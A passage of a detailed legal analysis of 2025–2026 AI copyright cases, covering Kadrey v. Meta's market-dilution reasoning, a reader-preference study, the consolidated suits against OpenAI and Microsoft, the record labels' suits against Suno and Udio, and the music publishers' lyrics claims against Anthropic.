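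That reply works only if the benefit is real and comes from the protected part of the books. The Copyright Office accepts that market harm must arise from an interest that copyright protects. In *Google Books*, Leval did not count sales that were lost because a snippet revealed a fact. A developer could similarly argue that readers choose an AI-written romance for its familiar plot, which no author owns. To rebut this, plaintiffs would need evidence that training on protected prose makes the competing books noticeably more attractive.

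The third objection is that dilution is a collective harm, while copyright belongs to individuals. The fourth factor concerns the market for "the copyrighted work", in the singular. The Authors Alliance told the Copyright Office that it could not think of a fair use case that took such a broad approach to market harm. Removing one memoir from Llama's training data would barely change what Llama can write, so an author could hardly trace a lost sale to the copying of her book.

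The usual answer is that *Campbell* also requires courts to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did, which lets a judge add together the effects of copying many books. Chhabria still required each plaintiff to show harm to the market for his or her own work, even if that harm came from the copying of many books. Alsup had similarly considered the copying in aggregate when he excused Anthropic's copying of whole books. If a developer can defend its copying in aggregate, it seems fair to let authors measure the effect in aggregate too.

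Some developers warned that the theory could amount to a ban on generative AI. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse rulings would stop the technology, because a developer that loses on fair use can pay for a licence. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Under Chhabria's reasoning, developers could still win despite some dilution, for instance when they train a model for nonprofit medical research.

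### Do readers prefer the AI's version?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), the best-known experiment on the subject, appeared a few months after the ruling. It tested whether AI can imitate well-known authors better than skilled human writers can. The team, which included the Columbia copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, related the results directly to Chhabria's four questions.

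The researchers chose 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Díaz, a plaintiff in *Kadrey*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing programmes and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each writer got 20 samples of an author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

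In a second test, the team bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and gave a separate copy of GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on each author's works. They left out the original passages that the writers were recreating and checked that the models had not repeated any text word for word.

Readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who served as experts but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgments. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI excerpt, and below 1 the human one.

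| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI | Chance of choosing fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written? | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers | Better written? | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts to the prompted AI's, but they preferred the AI's after the researchers fine-tuned the model. General readers already thought the prompted AI wrote better, although they had no clear preference on style. Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include editing the raw text into a coherent novel.

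The results are striking, but the AI competed with people imitating Atwood or Rushdie, not with the novelists themselves. The results therefore don't refute Chhabria's guess that famous authors would keep their readers, because someone looking for the new Atwood wants a book by her. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, arguing that convincing imitations threaten authors whose market value lies in a distinctive voice. That threat looks greater for writers whose readers like a certain kind of book and don't much mind who wrote it.

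The experiment also measured readers' preferences rather than sales. Readers saw no prices or author names and did not know that a machine had written half the excerpts. A novel is about two hundred times as long as the excerpts. General readers often disagreed about quality, so their average preference may hide very different tastes. However, the models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably write longer and better text.

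The study would have been little help to the plaintiffs on Chhabria's question about Llama itself, because the team tried a Llama 3.1 model but left it out when it followed the long instructions poorly. The study is more useful on his fourth question, about what the copying contributed. For the typical author, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of readers' choices by about 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality, which is good evidence that training on an author's books makes a model better at imitating that author. But the study doesn't measure what a general-purpose model gains from including those books in its original training, which was the copying at issue in *Kadrey*, because the team started from GPT-4o, which had already been trained on vast amounts of text.

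Chakrabarty and his co-authors draw a similar distinction. They think fine-tuning a model on one author's works to imitate that author should not be fair use, but that general-purpose models have a stronger claim to it. Chhabria had suggested in a footnote that training a model specifically to produce competing works could be less transformative.

In March 2026, more than 86,000 readers took a blind *New York Times* quiz, and 54% preferred the AI-written passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The quiz had a much larger sample than the experiment but is weaker evidence, because readers chose to take part and the margin was small. Neither measured what people buy. The evidence about sales in *Kadrey* came from Meta's expert and covered only a short period after one model's release. A future plaintiff could offer better evidence by comparing sales over time in a genre with many AI-written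 titles, such as romance, with sales in a genre that has few.

### The torrent claim and the appeal

The fair use ruling did not end the case, because the plaintiffs also say that Meta distributed their books. Meta had downloaded the shadow libraries with torrent software, which collects pieces of a file from many users' computers and, by default, uploads pieces to other users during and after the download. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the uploading after a download finished, but apparently not during it. Meta replies that even if it uploaded some data, this doesn't prove that it uploaded any of the plaintiffs' books.

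Chhabria left open the claim that Meta distributed books by uploading pieces of them while downloading, because distribution is a separate right from reproduction. Meta will find it harder to rely on Llama's purpose in defending against this claim, since any pieces it uploaded went to other file sharers. Chhabria also noted that Meta could apparently have changed the settings to download the books without uploading anything.

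In March 2026 he let the authors add a claim for contributory infringement, which alleges that Meta helped other people infringe. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim*, he criticised their lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner for not making the claim earlier, since it rested on the same facts. MLex reported that a Supreme Court decision on the same day made it harder to hold online networks responsible for their users' infringement, which may weaken the new claim.

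Expert evidence on these claims was due to close on 20 November 2026. The authors' opening brief is due on 11 December and Meta's response on 11 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Chhabria will hear the motions on 25 February 2027, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) reported. The blog attributed some of the delay to Entrepreneur Media's related suit against Meta.

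Parties normally can't appeal until there is a final judgment. In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal the fair use ruling to the Ninth Circuit early, and Meta objected that the ruling raised no novel legal question. On 8 July he decided to wait until the issue could reach the Ninth Circuit with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

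## The New York Times and the Authors Guild against OpenAI and Microsoft

Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* presented almost no evidence of market dilution. The authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft wrote their main brief after reading his opinion, and much of that brief argues dilution. Their case is before Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, alongside suits by the *New York Times* and other news publishers. Sag noted in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (2026) that Stein's ruling will be the first on AI training in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. Stein had not ruled as of 6 December 2026.

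### How the suits came together

The Authors Guild, an organisation of professional writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023. The *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, and others followed. In April 2025 a dozen of these cases went to Stein as a multidistrict litigation, which lets one judge handle the steps before trial in related federal suits (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

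The five news plaintiffs are the *Times*, the *Daily News* and its sister papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. Together they own 19 outlets. The book plaintiffs are the Guild and thirteen authors, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult, Jonathan Franzen and George R.R. Martin, who propose to represent a class of authors whose books the companies copied.

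The suits cover seven models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. They don't cover OpenAI's later reasoning models and agents, but a ruling on copying text for pretraining (the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word) would matter for those too.

On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial.

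| Who filed | What they want Stein to rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, against the authors | Using the books for pretraining was fair use, and so was downloading them |
| OpenAI, against the publishers | Training on articles and fetching them to answer users' questions were both fair use |
| Microsoft, against the authors | Training a language model is fair use |
| The authors | The downloading, the training and the sharing of books between the two companies each infringed, and Microsoft is liable for OpenAI's infringement |
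| The publishers | Partial judgment in their favour, because OpenAI copied their articles to build commercial substitutes |

Stein could deny all five of the rival motions and hold a trial, because when he considers each one he has to assume that a jury would resolve genuine factual disputes in favour of the side opposing it.

The publishers also claim that OpenAI violated section 1202 by stripping bylines and copyright notices from articles while preparing them for training. OpenAI replies that its software extracted readable text from web page code and dropped the rest, and that it did not intend to remove names. It relies on *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), in which the Second Circuit rejected a similar claim because the image service had stripped data mainly to avoid viruses and protect privacy. Section 1202 carries its own statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

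### Counting what ChatGPT repeats

Much of the evidence is redacted in the public filings, including traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' messages, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Most of the public numbers come from OpenAI.

OpenAI's figures rest on a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who assists Stein, ordered the company to hand it over. In November, OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had conceded more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about output. The publishers alleged in The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) that OpenAI already had searchable logs with users' identities removed and, by misdescribing them, forced everyone to settle for the sample.

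| Search | Conversations | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, news articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert, books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| Authors' side, books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

The news figures come from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and the book figures from the separate motion that OpenAI (2026) filed against the authors. The publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. Twelve of the 14 matched book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122.

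This is good evidence that ordinary ChatGPT users hardly ever receive passages from the plaintiffs' works. It is weaker evidence on other points. Most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news or novels, and those conversations lower the rate. It would be more useful to know how often the model repeated an article when a user was trying to read one. If 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, up to 2,000 conversations might have been relevant. The verbatim count includes only 24 of them because it leaves out the close summaries that the publishers also complain about. The rate also looks larger against ChatGPT's total use, since it implies about 1,200 verbatim passages in every billion conversations.

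The low rate partly reflects OpenAI's precautions. The company removes repeated passages from its training data because models tend to memorise text that appears many times. It also trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and checks output during generation against a list of sequences that its tests found the model was likely to repeat. These steps help OpenAI under *Google Books*, where Leval judged the product as Google had designed it, but the underlying models may still have memorised the text.

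The plaintiffs' experts tried to make the models reproduce the works. For the books, one expert sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of them a passage with an instruction to continue it. About 0.53% of the attempts worked. The longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the novel. For the news articles, experts used more than 250 million prompts and got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, averaging under 4.4% of each one. OpenAI presents these percentages as tiny, and they are for any single article, but if the publishers' experts tested nearly all of the works at issue, 2.6% would be as many as 280,000 articles.

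### What the plaintiffs count

The publishers accuse OpenAI of copying 10.8 million works. That figure and OpenAI's figure of 24 can both be correct, because the first counts works used as input and the second measures how little was reproduced in the output. Even with a low rate of regurgitation, OpenAI still has to justify the input copying as fair use.

The count of 10.8 million works doesn't measure the value of what OpenAI took. More than 95% of the *Times* works date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. The publishers' list includes a page of sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, which contain little that copyright protects. The count also doesn't convert directly into damages. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) seeks billions of dollars, and 10.8 million awards of $750 would come to $8.1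 billion. However, the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so OpenAI can argue that a day's newspaper qualifies for only one award, however many articles it contained.

The authors' strongest facts concern shadow libraries. OpenAI staff downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018 and downloaded more later, according to the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). One of them, Ben Mann, later co-founded Anthropic and downloaded LibGen there too. OpenAI called the two collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally but "Books1" and "Books2" in its GPT-3 paper. It deleted the files in the summer of 2022 over legal concerns, and the authors say it has never deleted any other training collection.

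OpenAI accepts that it used LibGen books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and says it trained none of the other five models on those files. Those models may still have been trained on some of the books, because OpenAI trained them partly on Common Crawl and other public websites, and it acknowledges that at least some of the books, or parts of them, appear on those sites. The number of books that OpenAI downloaded is redacted.

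### Learning language or replacing authors

OpenAI argues that novelists write for readers, whereas it copied their novels to find general patterns in language. Its best evidence is how it tests its models. During pretraining, engineers set some text aside and measure how well the model predicts it. A model that had only memorised its training books would do badly, so the engineers were plainly aiming at a general skill. The authors point to an OpenAI presentation which explained that the training objective makes models "want to regurgitate" their training text. Both accounts are accurate, because each training step rewards the model for predicting the exact next word, and the engineers then check whether it has learned anything broader.

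The authors also say that OpenAI intended to compete with them, which would make the training less transformative under Chhabria's footnote. In 2022 OpenAI hired Tarun Gogineni to improve its models' writing. He later posted that he wanted the models to finish Martin's series, a goal he called his "research mission", and he regarded the displacement of authors as "acceptable economic disruption". These statements are awkward for OpenAI, but it had trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before Gogineni arrived, so they are weak evidence of why it copied the LibGen books. The authors cite other internal documents about OpenAI's intent, most of them redacted.

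Their argument about justification is harder to answer. In *Warhol* the Supreme Court said that a copier may need a reason for using that particular work, and the authors contend that OpenAI had none, because it could have built a model that writes computer code or recommends a park without copying *A Game of Thrones*. They cite *Byrne v. British Broadcasting Corp.* (2001), in which Stein himself refused to let the BBC justify recording a song just by calling it "news reporting". He reasoned that the BBC would lose on the first factor if it had "equally informative non-infringing alternatives".

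OpenAI argues, as Alsup did in *Bartz*, that a model which needs hundreds of billions of words can reasonably use any one work among them. The scanning cases don't help OpenAI much, because no single novel was indispensable to GPT-4 in the way each book was to Google's search tool. OpenAI's better argument is that *Warhol* requires a special justification mainly when the copy and the original serve similar purposes. If Stein finds that training has a very different purpose, he may not ask why OpenAI needed Martin's books in particular.

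The two sides also disagree about whether downloading the books was a separate use. The authors rely on Alsup's treatment of Anthropic's pirated library and on *Texaco*, in which the Second Circuit refused to excuse a company's archive of photocopies just because the company did research. OpenAI relies on *Kadrey* and on *Google Books*, where Leval considered the scanning together with its purpose. It says it downloaded the books only to train models, whereas Anthropic kept a permanent library. The authors reply that OpenAI put the copies to other uses, and the Authors Guild accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of "trading the books between them as currency". OpenAI says that accusation was never in the authors' complaint.

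### Evidence of harm

OpenAI hired the economist Gregory Leonard to show that the authors lost nothing. He found no systematic fall in sales of their books after ChatGPT's launch. He also found no significant difference between sales of more than 100 of the books and sales of a control group that OpenAI had not used for training.

Comparison with the control group is a good test of whether ChatGPT replaces the particular books it trained on, but a poor test of dilution. A machine-written romance competes with every other romance, including those no developer copied, so dilution would reduce sales in both groups and leave the difference between them unchanged. Leonard's finding on the overall sales trend is more relevant to dilution, but it covers bestselling authors, the group Chhabria thought least likely to suffer.

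The authors offered no sales analysis to rebut him, and several testified that they knew of no specific lost sale. They rely instead on evidence about the market as a whole. They say that AI-generated books already make up a substantial share of new titles, though the figure is redacted, and they cite research that found such books had reached the top of the Kindle rankings while books without AI text, as a category, sold worse. This is much more evidence than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had, and it addresses several of Chhabria's questions, but it doesn't connect the loss to these thirteen authors or show how much the copying of their books contributed to it.

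OpenAI's main answer is a legal argument that harm from new books doesn't count, however large, if those books copy nobody's expression. It quotes the copyright scholar William Patry, whose treatise calls the dilution theory "nuts". It also compares dilution to the example in *Google Books* of a student who learns a fact from a snippet and never buys the biography. The comparison is reasonable for ideas and genre, but it fits less well if readers like a machine-written novel for a prose style learned from protected sentences.

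The alleged harm from pirated downloads is simpler, because OpenAI took free copies of books that were on sale. OpenAI says that one lost sale per title is too little to matter, and that it could have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand. The authors reply that courts must consider what would happen if everybody did the same. The Second Circuit considered that question in *Hachette* and was willing to infer the answer without sales data, so the authors' piracy argument seems to me stronger than their dilution argument.

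The publishers have a similar problem with evidence. The economist Avi Goldfarb studied individual users for OpenAI and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less. The publishers criticise his method but offer no traffic study of their own. OpenAI also points out that the *Times* has record subscriber numbers, but a company can grow and still lose customers to a rival.

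### Training and retrieval

The *Times* is unlikely to lose much when a model trains on its old articles, because few people would subscribe to read them. Retrieval is a greater threat to news publishers, since it supplies today's reporting to people who might otherwise visit their sites.

OpenAI added retrieval to ChatGPT in early 2023, and the motion calls the feature Browse. It works as follows:

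1. ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query. "When does MoMA open today" becomes a search for the museum's New York opening hours on that date.
2. The search engine Bing returns a list of results with short extracts, and the model picks the ones that look relevant.
3. Browse requests those pages and selects passages that bear on the question.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages, with links to the sources and a limit on the number of words it may take from any one of them.

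OpenAI argues that this is research on the user's behalf and that it passes on only facts. It says more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain about were search results from step 2, for which Browse never requested the article. Stein has already accepted part of this argument. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), he rejected a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of news stories infringed, because works that share only facts and ideas are not "substantially similar". But Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* reported that novelists' claims over ChatGPT's summaries of their books survived a motion to dismiss before him after a hearing in October 2025. The novelists had argued that the summaries reproduced characters and plots, which are invented, unlike the facts in news stories.

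The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and filed a brief supporting neither side, considers training probably fair use and retrieval probably not. The distinction makes sense under the Second Circuit's decisions. Someone who asks ChatGPT what happened in Congress this morning wants what a newspaper's reader wants, and in *TVEyes* the court gave a news-clipping service little credit for delivering the same news more conveniently. OpenAI can respond that Browse, unlike TVEyes, rewrites what it finds. If Stein agrees that a rewritten story takes nothing protected, the publishers would have to rely on the copies Browse makes before writing and the harm those copies do.

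As a fallback, OpenAI argues that publishers who knew how to block Browse and didn't gave implied permission for the copying. Websites can post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. OpenAI published instructions for blocking Browse, and the *Times* waited nearly a year before doing so. A New York trial judge rejected a similar argument in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a case about a news-monitoring service, though OpenAI says there was less evidence about robots.txt in that case. Even if the argument works, it only covers copies that Browse made before each publisher blocked it.

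### The Justice Department's statement

Three days before the motions, the Department of Justice sided with OpenAI on training in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). A federal statute lets the department send lawyers to any court case in which the United States has an interest, and the department identified that interest as American leadership in AI. It argued that requiring licences would leave training to a few rich companies and put American developers behind competitors in countries with weaker copyright enforcement.

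The department's legal argument starts from *Warhol*'s rule that a court must judge each use separately. The department treats collecting data, training on it and answering users as different uses, and its statement addresses only training. It calls training "extraordinarily transformative" because the developer copies a text to teach a model patterns, whereas the writer wanted to inform or entertain. It also argues that training can't substitute for the copied works because it shows nothing to the public, and that an article's owner can sue over any answer that reproduces it.

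The department called Chhabria's reasoning on dilution "deeply flawed". It said he had merged training and output into one use and then counted competition between works that share only a genre. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and argued that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. But Chhabria was worried about a machine that could produce competing books in enormous numbers, and one new novelist doesn't have that effect on a market.

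The department makes a stronger point when it notes that Chhabria reached his view without proper briefing. Its reading of the fourth factor is also close to that in *Google Books*, which discounted lost sales that came from unprotected facts.

The department doesn't apply its use-by-use method consistently. It calls training transformative partly because the resulting models can edit emails and translate documents, and it counts the creative work people do with them as a public benefit under the fourth factor. Both arguments rely on outputs, yet it tells Stein to ignore outputs as a different use when assessing harm. The method both helps and hurts OpenAI, which wants its downloads from LibGen judged as part of training, not separately.

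Sag also pointed out that the department separates training from output. In *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, the technology blog Techdirt agreed with the legal analysis but thought it might not help OpenAI, because the department had lost credibility with judges by filing bad briefs in other cases.

Stein may find the statement persuasive, but he doesn't have to follow it. The United States isn't a party, and the department has no special authority to interpret section 107. The department cited the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* to argue that Stein owes no deference to the Copyright Office's contrary report on dilution, and the same reasoning applies to the department's own opinion.

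### Fifty-six outside briefs

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, in which people and organisations outside the case offered their views. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which filed on the authors' side, had earlier counted 52, most of them supporting the copyright owners. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that OpenAI quoted 20 supportive briefs, counting the government's statement.

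Publishers, record companies, Hollywood unions, ProPublica, PEN America, the filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz backed the plaintiffs. Technology trade groups and the investment firm Khosla Ventures supported OpenAI and Microsoft, as did Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators and have an interest in the result. The companies' allies with less money at stake included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association. Writers were divided, with the Authors Alliance supporting OpenAI against the Authors Guild.

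Some of the most useful briefs may come from people who said they backed neither party, including Sag and the law professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, but such briefs can still help one side. The Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by Cate Blanchett and Steven Soderbergh, said they advocated no outcome but argued that licensing for AI training is workable. Hendrix pointed out that this favours the plaintiffs. Sag's theory of non-expressive use, on the other hand, would excuse most training.

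The number of briefs on each side has no legal weight. The briefs are mainly useful to Stein on questions where the parties' evidence is thin, such as whether licensing on this scale is practical and how dilution would work outside the market for bestsellers.

### The precedents that bind Stein

Stein has to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, whose decisions point in different directions.

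| Second Circuit decision | What it contributes | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| *Texaco* (1994) | A copier's research purpose doesn't excuse an archive of copies, and lost fees count where a working licensing system exists | Plaintiffs |
| *Bill Graham Archives* (2006) | Owners can't claim lost licence fees for a transformative use | OpenAI |
| *HathiTrust* (2014) | Only harm from substitution counts, but a use isn't transformative just because it is valuable | OpenAI on harm, plaintiffs on purpose |
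| *Google Books* (2015) | Copying whole books can be fair if the public sees too little to replace them | OpenAI |
| *TVEyes* (2018) | Delivering the same content more efficiently is only slightly transformative | Plaintiffs, mainly on retrieval |
| *Hachette* (2024) | The copier must prove the absence of market harm, and judges may infer harm without data | Plaintiffs |
| *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025) | Every copier needs a justification, which can include a public service that keeps the copies private | Both |

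Leval wrote *Romanova*, in which the Second Circuit revived a photographer's claim against a website that had republished her picture. The authors cite the opinion because it requires a justification for copying, and OpenAI cites it for its list of justifications that courts have accepted.

The biggest obstacle to the dilution argument in New York is *HathiTrust*, under which harm from a transformative use doesn't count. Stein could avoid that rule by finding that training isn't transformative, or by accepting Chhabria's point that indirect substitution is still substitution. Chhabria was not bound by a similar ruling from his own appeals court. Under *Bill Graham Archives*, lost licence fees also don't count if the use is transformative, so the plaintiffs need to win the argument over the purpose of the use before most of their evidence of harm can help them.

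If Stein treats each use separately, he could find the training fair use, hold OpenAI liable for the LibGen downloads and send retrieval to a jury. The losing side on each point would have reason to appeal to the Second Circuit, although it might have to wait for a final judgment or get permission to appeal earlier.

Stein had moved the deadline for the last briefs from October to 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). On 24 November, the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that briefing was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing. No hearing date had been announced by 6 December.

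## Music and image generators: Suno, Udio, Midjourney and Anthropic

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, can't argue as easily as OpenAI that its copying served a new purpose. Its program was trained on recordings of songs, and it turns a typed description into a finished song within seconds. OpenAI can tell Judge Stein that people use ChatGPT to write code and plan holidays, so copying novels to train it served a purpose the novelists never had.

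People listen to Suno's songs for much the same reasons as they listen to records. This is a problem for Suno under *Warhol*, where the shared purpose of two pictures counted against the copier. Universal Music and Sony Music, which are suing Suno, argue in UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that Suno's songs, like their own recordings, are "designed to entertain, evoke emotion, and stoke passion". They say Suno's only reason for training its models on recordings was to make competing ones.

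Suno would rather have the judge look at the training run than at the finished product. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admits showing its program millions of recordings but describes this as deriving statistics from them. Described that way, the training looks more like Google's counting of words in scanned books. Suno can also cite *Sega*, where Accolade studied a rival's games to sell its own. But the Third Circuit judged Ross by its finished search engine, and a judge who takes that approach to Suno will see a company that copied songs to sell its own, though the judge in Boston doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit.

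Two songs can serve different purposes. Someone who makes a joke song for a friend's birthday probably wouldn't have bought a record instead. The labels' argument is stronger for songs that customers put on Spotify, and Suno encouraged such uploads by advertising "radio-quality music" and giving paying subscribers commercial rights.

### The record labels' suits

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Boston and its rival Udio in New York. Suno had refused to disclose its training data, so the labels tested its program with the lyrics and descriptions of famous recordings. They got 29 songs resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", one of which had the same melodic shape on the words "go Johnny, go, go". Another song opened with the short audio signature of the producer CashMoneyAP, which is especially good evidence of copying because the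 prompt hadn't mentioned him.

The labels don't currently claim that these songs infringe. The copyright in a recording covers the actual recorded sounds, and section 114 of the Copyright Act lets anyone imitate them by recording new ones. Music publishers usually control a separate copyright in the melody and lyrics. The labels therefore base their claims on the copies Suno made for training. Suno can also cite section 114 against the dilution theory, arguing that Congress chose to allow competition from soundalikes. The labels can reply, as Chhabria did to Meta, that the competing songs owe their quality to unlicensed copying.

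**Stream ripping.** Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with tools such as YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. YouTube lets people play a video but hides the file's address behind a changing code, called a rolling cipher. The labels say Suno's tools broke the cipher, which would violate section 1201, a separate law against breaking technical protections. They also say fair use is no defence to that claim. If they're right, Suno could win its fair use argument on training and still owe up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

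Udio and Suno both argued that the law protects controls on access, and that the cipher controls only copying because anyone can watch the videos. Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2026) still let Sony's claim against Udio proceed in New York in April. Judge Dennis Saylor did the same in Boston in August, but said he would need evidence about how the cipher and the tools work.

Universal and Sony also asked to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the Suno case. That would have raised the maximum statutory damages from about $84 million to more than $9 billion. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026. Saylor refused because the extra works would delay a ruling on fair use. The labels responded with a new suit over 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026).

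On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the new suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The parties have until 22 June 2027 to file motions for judgment in the first suit, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

### Settlements and licensed products

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Sony has settled with neither.

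| Record company | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled and licensed | Still suing |
| Warner | Settled and licensed | Settled and licensed |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

Udio accepted the tighter limits. Its deal with Universal keeps users' songs in a "walled garden", where people can play and share them on Udio but can't take them elsewhere. Udio also agreed to filtering and fingerprinting, which makes its songs identifiable, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. The settlements provided for a subscription service in 2026 with models trained on licensed songs.

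Suno kept downloads but capped them from 3 September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* gives the new limits:

| Plan | Monthly price | Downloads before | Downloads now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No download cap, 50 credits a day for making songs | 7 in total, for personal use |
| Pro | $8–$10 | Unlimited | 20 a month |
| Premier | $24–$30 | Unlimited | 60 a month |

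Suno said the download caps would make it harder for "bad actors" to export songs in bulk. Some people had uploaded AI songs to streaming services and used artificial plays to collect royalties. But subscribers can buy more downloads, and Premier customers can still export without limit from Suno's editing software. Suno also prohibits users from ripping streams of its songs.

On 9 September Suno replaced its models with a new generation, v6. Its product chief, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. The user data consists of users' choices between two songs. The licensed music came from partners including Warner, BMG and Believe. Suno shares revenue with these partners and plans products that let fans make music with the voices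 or compositions of artists who opt in.

Suno calls v6 its best model yet. If that's true and v6 was trained without unlicensed music, it undercuts the labels' claim that Suno needed their recordings to make convincing music, but it also makes it harder for Suno to justify having copied them. Universal and Sony allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The songs users compared before v6 came out were made by older models, so some influence from the disputed recordings is plausible.

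The settlements don't determine how much the musicians get. Brody said the rightsholders are responsible for distributing Suno's payments. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The *Bartz* settlement needed a judge's approval because it covered a class of owners, but the music settlements were private deals between companies.

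### Lyrics in Claude

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 in *Concord v. Anthropic*. They allege that the company copied the lyrics to 499 songs to train Claude, and that Claude then reproduced them for users.

In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics. The publishers also wanted her to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued. She refused in March 2025 because their list of songs kept growing, which would have made an order hard to enforce, and because she thought money could compensate them for any harm.

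Both sides then asked Lee to decide fair use without a trial. In March 2026 the publishers argued that Claude had produced the original lyrics, distorted versions of them and new lyrics that could replace them, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). They say this makes their case different from *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, whose plaintiffs showed no infringing output.

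Because song lyrics are short, this evidence is more damaging than it would be for a book. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert could extract at most fifty words from a plaintiff's book. That is a trivial part of a memoir but can be the whole chorus of a song. Someone who gets a song's full lyrics from Claude has no need to look them up on a licensed lyrics site.

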